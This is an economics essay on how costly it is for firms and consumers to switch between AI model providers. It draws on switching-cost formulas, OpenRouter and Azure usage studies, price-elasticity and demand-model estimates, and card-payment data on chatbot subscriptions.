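Analysts often have only prices and market shares. Shy (2002), in *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs*, showed how to calculate switching costs from these data by assuming that each firm charges the highest price its rival would not want to undercut.

Take two firms, A and B, and let m be A's share of customers. B now earns (1 − m) × P_B per customer in the whole market. If B undercut A by enough to cover A's customers' switching cost s, it would win everyone and earn P_A − s per customer. Setting the two equal gives

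s = P_A − (1 − m) × P_B.

If chatbots A and B each cost $20 a month and A has 60% of subscribers, the switching cost is $12 for A's customers (20 − 0.4 × 20) and $8 for B's (20 − 0.6 × 20).

The method treats the products as identical, so it counts any advantage of A as a switching cost. When prices are equal, the formula reduces to the price times the firm's own share, so the market leader's customers always seem the most locked in. The estimate also depends on the billing period, and using the yearly price of $240 instead of the monthly $20 raises it from $12 to $144. The formula also leaves out running costs, which matter for AI. If each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, using margins instead of prices halves the monthly estimate from $12 to $6.

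Salies (2012), in *Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model*, reworked Shy's figures for Finnish banks. Moving from one bank to the smallest bank cost $464, while moving the other way cost less than $5, although the paperwork was presumably much the same. For customers moving to the largest bank, the cost was negative. Salies explains negative values by treating each estimate as the cost of moving minus the extra value customers expect from the other firm. This makes the numbers easier to believe, but they no longer separate switching costs from preference, so the method offers at best a rough first look at switching between AI models.

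### What replaced payment cards reveal

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied inertia using the replacement of expired, lost or stolen bank cards. Subscriptions normally continue if the customer does nothing, but when a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to give the seller the new details or the subscription ends. A card's expiry date is unrelated to how much its owner values a service, so a jump in cancellations when the card is replaced is a sign of inertia.

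Researchers used US card records from 2017 to 2021 to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, including entertainment services and newspapers, for two years. All the cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Around the replacement, the share of initial subscribers still paying fell by about 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months.

Some people might have moved the subscription to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully after the replacement, which suggests that people kept using the account as before.

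Inattention and switching costs can each explain the jump, but a lasting preference can't. Einav and colleagues fitted a separate model for each explanation. In the inattention model, subscribers had an average 18% chance of considering the subscription in any given month, ranging from about 4% to 50% across services. Inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% in that model and 120% in the switching-cost model. The researchers think inattention is probably the stronger force, but they base this on other studies because their own data can't settle it. A rule requiring subscribers to actively renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue in one model and 48% in the other.

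These estimates take the original subscribers and the prices as given. They also measure cancellation, so they don't separate people who switched to a rival from people who stopped buying. The findings probably apply better to a person with a $20 chatbot subscription than to a firm with a $30,000 monthly bill that somebody has to approve.

### Adding up one buyer's switching cost

A firm is often better off pricing the work of switching directly. The retailer's $60,000 covered only new prompts (the instructions its software gives the model), testing and staff training. The invented figures below add the other costs, and compare switching to another developer with moving to the current developer's next model.

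| Part of the cost | Leaving for a rival | Moving to the developer's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| Retraining staff | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Re-integration with the retailer's other software | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Re-testing quality and safety | $34,000 | $28,000 |
| Security and legal approvals | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Contract penalties | $15,000 | $0 |
| Lost data, such as stored conversation histories | $6,000 | $0 |
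| Total | $96,000 | $43,000 |

Let S be the total cost of leaving, G the yearly saving and H the number of years before the retailer would have to do the work again. Moving saves money if G × H is greater than S. After the developer's 10% price rise, a rival at the old price would save the retailer $36,000 a year, so the new model would have to last 2.7 years to recover the cost of leaving. If it lasted only one year, the rival would need to charge about $25,000 a month, 24% less than the retailer's new bill of $33,000.

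Differences in quality change the result substantially. At 4 cents a conversation, one extra percentage point of resolved queries saves the retailer $40,000 a month. With a rival that resolved 0.2 points more, the retailer would recover the $96,000 cost of switching in a year. It would have trouble detecting such a small gain, since a test on a thousand conversations has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A five-point lead would be detectable and would pay for the move in two weeks.

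The same arithmetic applies to the risk of a bad changeover. If the new model's resolution rate were two percentage points lower for a month while staff corrected its prompts, the retailer would lose $80,000, nearly as much as the total in the table. The retailer should multiply that loss by its probability and add the result to S. Hours recorded in real migrations are a better basis for estimating S than guesses like these.

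When a developer retires a model, its customers have to do some of the work of switching even if they stay with that developer. The retailer would spend $43,000 to stay, so leaving would cost only $53,000 more, and the saving would cover that in 18 months instead of 32. Retirement therefore affects API customers somewhat as card replacement affects subscribers. If many more customers leave at retirement than in ordinary months, switching costs or inattention probably kept them from leaving earlier.

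### Why entrants can still get in

High switching costs help a developer keep its existing customers, but they don't protect it from competition for customers who have yet to choose. Beggs and Klemperer found that switching costs make a market more attractive to an entrant, even though many of its customers are already committed to the incumbent.

Suppose an incumbent has 1,000 locked-in customers who will each pay $30 a month and cost $10 to serve. To win new customers, it would have to charge everyone $20. If there are 400 new customers, charging $20 would earn at most $14,000 a month (1,400 × $10), while charging $30 earns $20,000 from the locked-in customers alone. The incumbent therefore keeps its price at $30, and an entrant can win all 400 by charging slightly less. If there are 3,000 new customers, the incumbent would cut its price to $20. The entrant would then face tougher competition,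 but it could compete for three quarters of the market.

This opening disappears if the incumbent can offer new customers a separate discount. Growth does not always make firms compete for new customers either. Viard found that although the toll-free market was growing rapidly, the phone companies had still gained more from charging locked-in customers high prices than from competing for new ones.

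Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs make small-scale entry easy and large-scale entry hard. A company that hosts open-weight models can start with a few customers, but a new frontier developer has to recover the cost of training and may need to take customers from its rivals. New buyers may also avoid a supplier that can survive only if it grows large.

Much of the growth in AI spending may come from firms that have already paid to approve and integrate a supplier. Suppose total spending doubles in a year, existing customers account for 80% of the increase, and they all keep their work with their present supplier. Only a tenth of that year's spending is then open to an entrant.

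## What developers' usage records show about switching between models

The retailer's estimate that leaving its supplier would cost $96,000 is a forecast, while usage records show which buyers moved their work and which models gained it. The main studies use records from OpenRouter, a model router, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Both sources leave out large groups of buyers.

### Whose usage the records cover

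OpenRouter passes requests to more than 400 models and publishes how many tokens each one processes, so researchers can collect the figures from its website or from archived copies. For *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) licensed more detailed data, covering anonymised records of millions of accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens that AI models process worldwide.

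OpenRouter customers probably switch models more easily than most. They can do it by editing one string in their software, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They may still have to test the new model, but they avoid most of the re-integration work and the contract penalties that the retailer would face. Programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use.

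These records leave out people who use ChatGPT or another developer's own app, as well as large firms with negotiated contracts. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that some popular coding tools, such as Cursor, either don't use OpenRouter or don't disclose that they do. Zhang and colleagues expect app users to leave an old model at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers do, because developers usually change the default model in their own apps on release day. They expect large firms that have tested and approved a model to switch more slowly.

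The Azure records cover more established companies. Demirer and colleagues had each firm's daily usage from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's AI service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in most of that year. But OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. The records can show a firm moving from one OpenAI model to the next, but a firm that moved its work to Anthropic would only appear to use Azure less.

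### What launches did to rival models

AI companies release new models often, and each release gives buyers a reason to reconsider which model they use. Fradkin studied three launches in early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues studied six on OpenRouter that year, plotting usage of the new model and its most popular rivals for 20 days before and after each launch. In this method, which economists call an interrupted time series, the researcher treats any sudden change at the launch date as an effect of the launch.

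Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immediately fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell in much the same way after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, although many customers kept using the older model.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released on 5 February, soon had more usage than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, yet usage of those models did not decline, and total usage on the platform grew. The same happened in August 2025 with Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI. It gained a very large share within a week, while usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the Grok model had enlarged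 the market. This may be partly because it was free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool, so people may have used it for work they would not have paid for.

The method assumes that nothing else changed demand in the same weeks, and that the launch did not bring new customers to the platform or drive old ones away. Fast market growth also makes substitution harder to detect. OpenRouter's daily volume rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens between January and April 2025, or about 13% a week. At that rate, a rival that kept pace would have grown by around 40% in 20 days. If its usage stayed flat, it ended up about 30% below that level, even though the chart shows no drop. This may have happened when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, because usage of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's V3 levelled off as Gemini's grew. Demirer and colleagues saw no sudden break at the launch date, so they could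 not attribute the slowdown to Gemini.

On Azure, the shares of firms using each of the two most popular models were roughly flat until GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, then immediately fell steeply. This resembles what happened after the Claude launches, but Azure customers had few widely used alternatives from other developers.

Over longer periods, competition from other developers matters more. Zhang and colleagues followed model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, and classed a version as frontier if its capability was in the top tenth when it entered. The median frontier version lost half of its share of revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period and kept about 4% of that share after a year. The researchers attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer versions from other developers and almost none to price competition. The developer's own newer versions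 took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely a developer's versions substitute for one another.

This seems to contradict the Claude 3.7 case, but a customer who can upgrade to the next Claude in a day may take months to test a competitor, and a 20-day window would miss a switch that slow. The studies also measure different things. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose nearly all its share without losing much revenue. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8% less than before. Rivals therefore won much of their share by attracting new spending. Some of that spending came from existing customers, though, since versions lost share within the applications that used them.

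The speed of the decline also depends on the work. In programming, a frontier version's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks, while in role-play, where users write stories or talk with fictional characters, the same drop took seven months. In translation, the share did not decline. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because a version's share falls at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the rate at which rivals improve. A translation customer who already gets good enough results gains little from a better model.

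### Using several models at once

A launch study cannot show whether customers keep several models in use. On Azure, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used at least two models in June 2025 sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. A substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of their usage. A firm halfway through an upgrade would also count as using two models that month.

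Borri and colleagues found that the average OpenRouter account used more than five models and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. If these counts cover an account's whole history, some of the variety comes from customers replacing old model versions with new ones. Fradkin found that the coding tools Cline and Roo Code both relied mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. These totals don't establish that individual programmers used both models, because they could be the same if each programmer used only one.

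Sending even a small share of work to a second model may help a firm if its main supplier fails. A firm that sends 5% of its work to another model has already connected to it and knows something about its errors, so it has done part of the work of switching.

### Price competition between hosts of the same model

Comparing prices and usage across models hides much of buyers' response to price, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, and took this as a sign that demand responds little to price.

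Demirer and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they compared all the open-weight models in their data without adjusting for quality, they estimated an own-price elasticity of −0.55. When they compared companies that host the same open-weight model, which holds the model's quality constant, the estimate was −1.08. Their preferred estimate, −1.11, also adjusts for each host's lasting advantages and for daily changes in demand for each model, so it uses only changes over time in a host's price relative to other hosts of the same model.

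That figure has a standard error of 0.22, which implies a 95% range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5. OpenRouter also chooses the host unless the customer names one, and its software favours cheaper hosts, so part of the response comes from an algorithm. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that speed, context length (how much text a model can process at once) and error handling varied considerably between hosts, while list prices varied much less, so the hosts are not selling identical services.

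Another reason for caution is that, under the margin rule used in market definition, an elasticity of −1.11 implies a margin of 90%, which ten companies selling the same model seem unlikely to all sustain. Customers probably respond more strongly to prices over several months than from one day to the next. The estimate also measures switching between hosts, so a low figure would not mean that customers are unwilling to change models.

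### Why closed models are harder to study

The same approach doesn't work for closed models, because the developer and its cloud partners usually charge the same price. Prices also rarely change. Demirer and colleagues recorded a price change in 1.8% of weekly observations for closed models and 5.5% for open-weight ones, or 0.9% and 10.5% when weighted by tokens. Zhang and colleagues, with data up to October 2026, found that the posted price of a closed model version changed in 4.8% of months.

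Developers tend to change prices when they release a new version. *There's not enough AI* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. If customers stay when a new version costs more, a researcher cannot tell whether they are insensitive to price or think the better model is worth the extra money.

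### Cheaper models that buyers passed over

The price gap between open-weight and closed models is much larger than any of these price changes. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87 to 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December.

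In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate how much customers could have saved by switching from closed to open-weight models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue, at around six times the price of open-weight models. Nagle and Yue found cases where customers used a closed model although an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher. Moving that usage to the better open-weight model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They applied this reduction to an estimated $35.1 billion in total spending on AI models, which gave $24.8 billion in unused savings for 2025. Other scaling methods gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

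Nagle and Yue list switching costs, brand, trust and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons for buyers' choices, but they cannot separate their effects. They don't claim that buyers were irrational. They compare prices per token, not per completed task.

Some buyers would save little by switching to a cheaper model. An 87% lower price would save the furniture retailer 2.9 cents a conversation, which is less than it would lose if the open-weight model resolved one percentage point fewer queries. The retailer's tests could not detect a gap that small.

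Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate of missed savings is conservative because OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to try open-weight models. That would be true if other buyers passed up the same savings for the same reasons. But a bank that isn't allowed to use a particular model hasn't missed a saving by avoiding it.

Since then, the split between open-weight and closed models on OpenRouter has reversed. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading US developers had 23% of traffic by July 2026, although their total usage was still rising. Chinese models led the change. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026)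 reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of tokens in late 2024 to more than half in early 2026.

Much of the growth in the use of open-weight models may be new work rather than work that closed models lost. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model uses outside tools grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all tokens by April 2026. These requests use many tokens, which makes a low price per token more attractive. Open-weight models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If they still cost about 16% as much as closed models, as they did in Nagle and Yue's data, 69% of tokens would account for only about 26% of spending.

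### A demand model with two groups

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, tried to estimate how sales move between models when prices change. The study covers 53 models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Changes in individual models' own prices accounted for only about 0.02% of price variation, far too little for this estimate. Lisk therefore merged the models into 20 products, one for each combination of developer and tier (flagship, balanced or value), and used the average price customers paid for each.

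Those averages change much more, but partly because customers switch models. Suppose a developer's value tier contains a $3 model and a $1 model. If customers shift to the $1 model, the average price falls even though the developer has changed neither price. Lisk tries to correct for this with other variables that help predict price, such as the number of rival products and the quality of the developer's other models. The correction works only if these variables affect demand solely through price. That condition could fail if, for example, a developer's strong flagship increases demand for its cheaper models by improving their reputation.

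Lisk then used a nested logit, an extension of the plain logit that sorts products into groups and lets customers prefer to stay within a group. Lisk used two groups, open-weight and closed. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(s / s₀) = α ln(p) + σ ln(w) + other factors,

where s is the product's share of the whole market, s₀ is the share of buyers who choose none of the 20 products, p is the price and w is the product's share within its own group. The coefficient α measures the response to price. The coefficient σ measures how much customers stay within a group. At 0, the groups make no difference and the equation becomes a plain logit. Close to 1, almost nobody leaves the group.

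Lisk estimated α at −0.21 and σ at 0.78, which gives an average own-price elasticity of −0.78. The average cross-price elasticity was 0.126 between products in the same group, about 15 times the 0.008 between products in different groups. If a closed product's price rises by 10%, sales of another closed product rise by about 1.3%, while sales of an open-weight product rise by less than 0.1%.

The estimates also imply diversion ratios, the shares of a product's lost sales that would go to each alternative. For a closed product with the average elasticity, about 84% would go to other closed products and 13% outside the 20 products. Only 3% would go to open-weight models, even though they had about 21% of the tokens in Lisk's data.

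That last figure depends on an assumption. OpenRouter doesn't record what people do when they leave. They might buy directly from a developer, use a chatbot subscription or stop using AI for the task. Lisk had to assume a size for the whole market and set it at twice the observed usage, then tried other sizes:

| Assumed market, as a multiple of observed usage | Share of market outside the 20 products | Own-price elasticity | Ratio of same-group to cross-group elasticity |
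|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | −1.10 | 13.2 |
| 2.0 | 50% | −0.78 | 13.4 |
| 2.5 | 60% | −1.21 | 52.5 |
| 3.0 | 67% | +0.75 | Not meaningful |

The ratio barely changes between the first two rows, so Lisk trusts it more than the elasticity. If the market is assumed to be three times the observed usage, σ rises above 1 and the model breaks down. If OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, a market that included all AI use would be about 50 times the observed usage. Lisk's results therefore apply to a small market around OpenRouter, and nobody has measured that market's boundary.

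Lisk also chose the two groups in advance, so although customers tend to stay within them, a split by price or by task might fit better. Cross-price elasticity measures only the response to price, so even if it is low, open-weight models could still win customers from closed ones in other ways. Open-weight models gained most of their 2026 share after Lisk's data end, and better quality could have brought in customers who had ignored lower prices.

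### Why an elasticity smaller than 1 can't last

A profit-maximising seller would raise its price if an elasticity of −0.78 were its customers' full response. Suppose the retailer's developer sells 1,000 units at $30, with a running cost of $10 each, and raises its price by 10%. With that elasticity, sales fall to 922 units at $33. Revenue rises from $30,000 to $30,426 while costs fall, so monthly profit increases from $20,000 to $21,206. The developer would keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive to it.

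The margin rule gives the same answer. An elasticity of −0.78 implies a margin of 1 / 0.78, or 128% of the price, which is possible only if the running cost is negative.

The short-run figure can still be correct if customers need time to leave. If the developer's 10% price rise eventually reduces its sales by 20%, it will sell 800 units at a $23 margin and earn $18,400, less than before. A forward-looking developer would keep the lower price even though a rise would increase profit in the first month. Lisk suggests that developers may be pricing low to win users who will later find it hard to switch, as in the two-period model of switching costs. The merged products may also make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

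An analyst who put −0.78 into the hypothetical monopolist test would find that each of Lisk's products was a market by itself.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, the prices of two closed models on OpenRouter fell sharply while their quality stayed the same. OpenAI had launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July: Sol, the most capable, Terra, and Luna, the cheapest. Terra and Luna sold at half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI cut its list prices for Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that Sol's price stayed the same. While both cuts applied, Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less.

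OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily usage during the discounts with average daily usage from 8 to 26 July. The spending and elasticity rows below are calculated from its figures, using the prices that applied from 30 July. The elasticities also allow for Sol's growth, and they use logarithms because the changes are so large.

| | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
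| Price compared with launch | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Daily tokens compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times | 1.1 times |
| Customers' spending compared with before | About 2.2 times | About 1.4 times | About 1.1 times |
| Implied own-price elasticity | About −1.8 | About −1.1 | – |

Customers spent more in total on both discounted models, even though each token cost much less. The post links this to the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on a resource overall when it becomes cheaper. This happens when the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1 in absolute value.

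These are probably the best public figures on how buyers respond to the price of a closed model, but the comparison period covers Terra and Luna's first weeks on sale, when usage was likely to grow anyway. Sol launched on the same day and grew by only 11%, which makes launch growth a less likely explanation, though the discounts may have drawn some customers away from Sol. Customers may also have hurried to use the discounts before they ended. OpenRouter earns a fee on usage, so it has a reason to show that discounts work.

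What the usage figures show also depends on why OpenAI cut its list prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes engineering work that helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. A price cut that follows a fall in costs is good evidence of how customers respond to price, because it doesn't depend on demand at the time. But Axios also pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If OpenAI cut prices because it expected to lose customers, usage would have fallen without the cuts, and the figures understate how strongly customers responded.

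Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other developers' models lost 5.3 points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of the gain to competitors. That fraction is not quite a diversion ratio, because usage of competing models rose slightly during the discounts, and their share fell only because total usage grew faster. If OpenRouter handled 100 units a day before the discounts and 110 during them, competitors would have gone from 92.9 units to 96.4. If their usage would have grown by 10% without the discounts, the discounts reduced it by about 6 units a day. If the discounts caused all of the platform's growth, they didn't reduce competitors' usage at all.

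The discounts ended on 14 August, and over the next six days Terra and Luna's daily usage averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer. Of more than 100,000 customers who had used either model, 32% continued to use one and 18% used at least as much as before. The continuing customers must have been much larger than average. Their continued use could be state dependence, but Terra still cost 20% less than at launch and Luna 80% less, so customers may have kept buying because of the lower prices.

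### Who stays with a model

Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of customers who began using a model at about the same time. Most customers left quickly. In the two groups that lasted best, which started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, around 40% of customers were still using the model in the fifth month. Customers in later groups left much sooner. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only the group that started at its launch in July 2024 showed lasting use.

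A new model is sometimes the first to do a particular job well, and the customers who needed that job done build their software around it. The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect. Later customers had other models that could do the same work. No group of customers stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its launch seemed to enlarge the market, but its share was negligible by December 2025.

The early customers may also have been different from the later ones. A firm that has waited a year for a model good enough to check its contracts will probably sign up in the first month and stay, whether or not switching is hard. Someone who arrives four months later may only be curious. Some DeepSeek customers left and then came back, which suggests they had tried alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. The study counts customers, not tokens, so a large firm and a hobbyist have equal weight.

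Fradkin found a similar puzzle in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude still had more usage, perhaps partly because Google at first limited how much developers could use the free trial version of Gemini. Other possible reasons Fradkin suggests are brand, better integration with coding tools, and qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Programmers may have stayed with Claude because of its integration even if Gemini would have done their work better, or because Claude was better at their work in ways the benchmark missed.

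## What card payments show about consumers switching chatbots

The OpenRouter and Azure records mostly cover software developers and firms, and leave out people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, put such subscriptions at about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. They used card payments to track who subscribed, for how long, and which rival those subscribers paid next. They conclude that consumers treat the main chatbots as increasingly close substitutes.

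### Whose cards the data cover

The records, from the payment processor Fiserv, cover 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. The researchers used the description attached to each payment to identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They followed each person from month to month using an anonymous identifier.

Someone who mainly uses a card outside the data could wrongly appear to have no subscription. The main analysis in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) therefore keeps only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which reduces the sample to 82 million people. The filter doesn't help with people who buy groceries on a card in the data and pay for subscriptions with one outside it.

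In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four providers; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Two banks found similar shares among their own customers. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) put the share of households paying for AI at about 3%, and PNC Bank put it at about 2%, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. By October 2026, 4.5% of US consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026), though some of that difference may come from differing methods.

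The data exclude people on free plans and people whose employers pay. They may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, according to Faisal (2026) in *Harvard Study*. A subscriber who moves to app-store billing, or whose employer buys a licence, therefore looks like one who cancelled. Moves to an employer's licence may be common, because many people pay for AI themselves to use it at work. In Britain, 16% of people in office-based jobs such as academia and IT have a personal subscription, against 2.5% of nurses and midwives, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026).

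Two of the four researchers have ties to Fiserv. Vincent Yao is a paid consultant to the company, and he and Mark Egan are unpaid members of its advisory council. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the study. Fiserv has an interest in showing that its data are useful, but no obvious stake in whether chatbots are close substitutes.

### Fewer people pay for two chatbots

Subscribers commonly pay for more than one service. The shares of consumers who pay OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 2.9%, which is also the share who pay any provider. Allowing for rounding, the number of second subscriptions must therefore be about equal to the number of Google and xAI subscriptions combined.

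Paying for two chatbots at the same time has become less common as the services' capabilities have grown. Someone might once have paid for one chatbot to write code and another to analyse long documents, but the second subscription adds little when both chatbots can do both jobs.

Free plans let people keep using several chatbots while paying for only one. In a survey of 840 US consumers who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot, according to PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*. These shares add up to 161%, so many respondents had used at least two. A fall in the number of people paying for more than one chatbot therefore doesn't show that people have stopped using a second one.

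### How long subscribers stay

Egan and colleagues found that 20% to 45% of a provider's new customers were still paying a year later. The table's figures for each provider come from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026), except xAI's twelve-month figure, which comes from *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

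| Still paying after | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | About 45% |
| Anthropic | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 30% |
| xAI | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 33% |
| Google | – | – | – | Just over 20% |

凤凰网 reports 25% for Google, but Kitson's lower figure fits better with the bottom of the researchers' range. Netflix and Spotify keep about 70% of their subscribers for a year.

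Most subscriber losses come early. OpenAI loses 23% of its new subscribers in the first month, about 8% a month over the next two, and about 3% a month from the seventh month to the twelfth. Anthropic's monthly losses fall similarly, from about 35% in the first month to about 5%. Many people seem to buy one month to try a chatbot.

### What happens when a better model comes out

When OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, more of its rivals' customers started paying that company. Kitson describes the measure as the share of consumers who paid only a rival one month and paid the releasing company the next. That share rose about 25% in the month of the release and was still up 23% a month later.

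That is a 25% rise on the usual rate, so its importance depends on what the usual rate is. If 2 in every 100 of a rival's customers start paying the company in an ordinary month, a release raises the number to 2.5. As Kitson describes it, the measure also counts people who add the new service and keep the old one. The rise is therefore good evidence that consumers notice quality and act on it within weeks, but weaker evidence of how many leave their old service.

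The number of consumers paying Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6 in February. But OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense that month led to a spike in uninstalls of its app, and Claude reached first place in the US App Store, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. So some of Anthropic's new customers may have been reacting to the deal rather than the model.

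British bank and card data show a similar change. Claude's share of consumer spending on AI subscriptions billed directly by the provider rose from 7% to 29% between December 2025 and July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%. Some of Claude's gain came from subscribers taking more expensive plans. The number of UK subscribers was roughly doubling each year. If total spending grew at the same pace, it rose by about half over those seven months, and spending on ChatGPT still rose by about 7%.

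Growth of this kind may explain why another study found little switching at launches. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, summarized in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, used worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that one leading model took users from another. App-store data include people who use the free versions, who can install a new chatbot without giving up the old one and so have less reason to choose between them than someone paying $20 a month.

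### Separating a taste for AI from a taste for one chatbot

If the records show that people who pay for ChatGPT are unusually likely to pay for Claude as well, the two chatbots may be complements, each making the other more useful. But they could still be close substitutes if those people are keen on AI. Egan and colleagues separate these explanations with a model based on a method from the economist Matthew Gentzkow's 2007 study of newspapers.

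In simplified form, a consumer's benefit from service A is

u(A) = average appeal of A + the consumer's own taste for A − price sensitivity × price of A,

and the benefit from paying for both A and B is

u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) + Γ.

Each month the consumer picks the option with the highest benefit, which may be to buy neither product. The term Γ (gamma) is the extra value of having the two products together. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

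Suppose a consumer values ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $28, and each costs $20. Subscribing to ChatGPT alone leaves a gain of $10, and subscribing to Claude alone leaves $8. If the services overlap a little and Γ is −$5, subscribing to both leaves $13, so the consumer takes both. If they come to do mostly the same things and Γ falls to −$15, subscribing to both leaves only $3, so the consumer keeps ChatGPT alone. The model therefore predicts that multihoming declines as services become closer substitutes, which is consistent with the decline the researchers observed.

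To estimate Γ, the researchers need to observe the same people over several months. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are keen on AI and the rest never pay for it. Each keen person pays for ChatGPT in six months out of ten and for Claude in five, deciding on each separately. In an average month, 60 people pay for ChatGPT, 50 for Claude and 30 for both. If payments were spread randomly over all 10,000 people, fewer than one would be expected to pay for both, so a single month of data would make the services look like strong complements. Over ten months, however, each keen person pays for both in three, as expected if the two decisions are independent. The overlap comes entirely from these people's interest in AI, and Γ is zero. If the same people had paid for both in only one month out of ten, Γ would be negative.

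This works if a person's tastes are fairly stable. A student who subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude to finish a thesis and then cancels both will make the services look like complements. So will someone who starts paying for Claude and forgets to cancel ChatGPT. But a person whose work gradually changes to suit Claude better will make them look like substitutes.

Egan and colleagues found that consumers differ a great deal in how much they value AI overall and much less in which provider they prefer. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between consumers' tastes for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two tastes vary equally and share a single common component, that component accounts for 89% of the variation in each, and a preference specific to that provider accounts for the other 11%.

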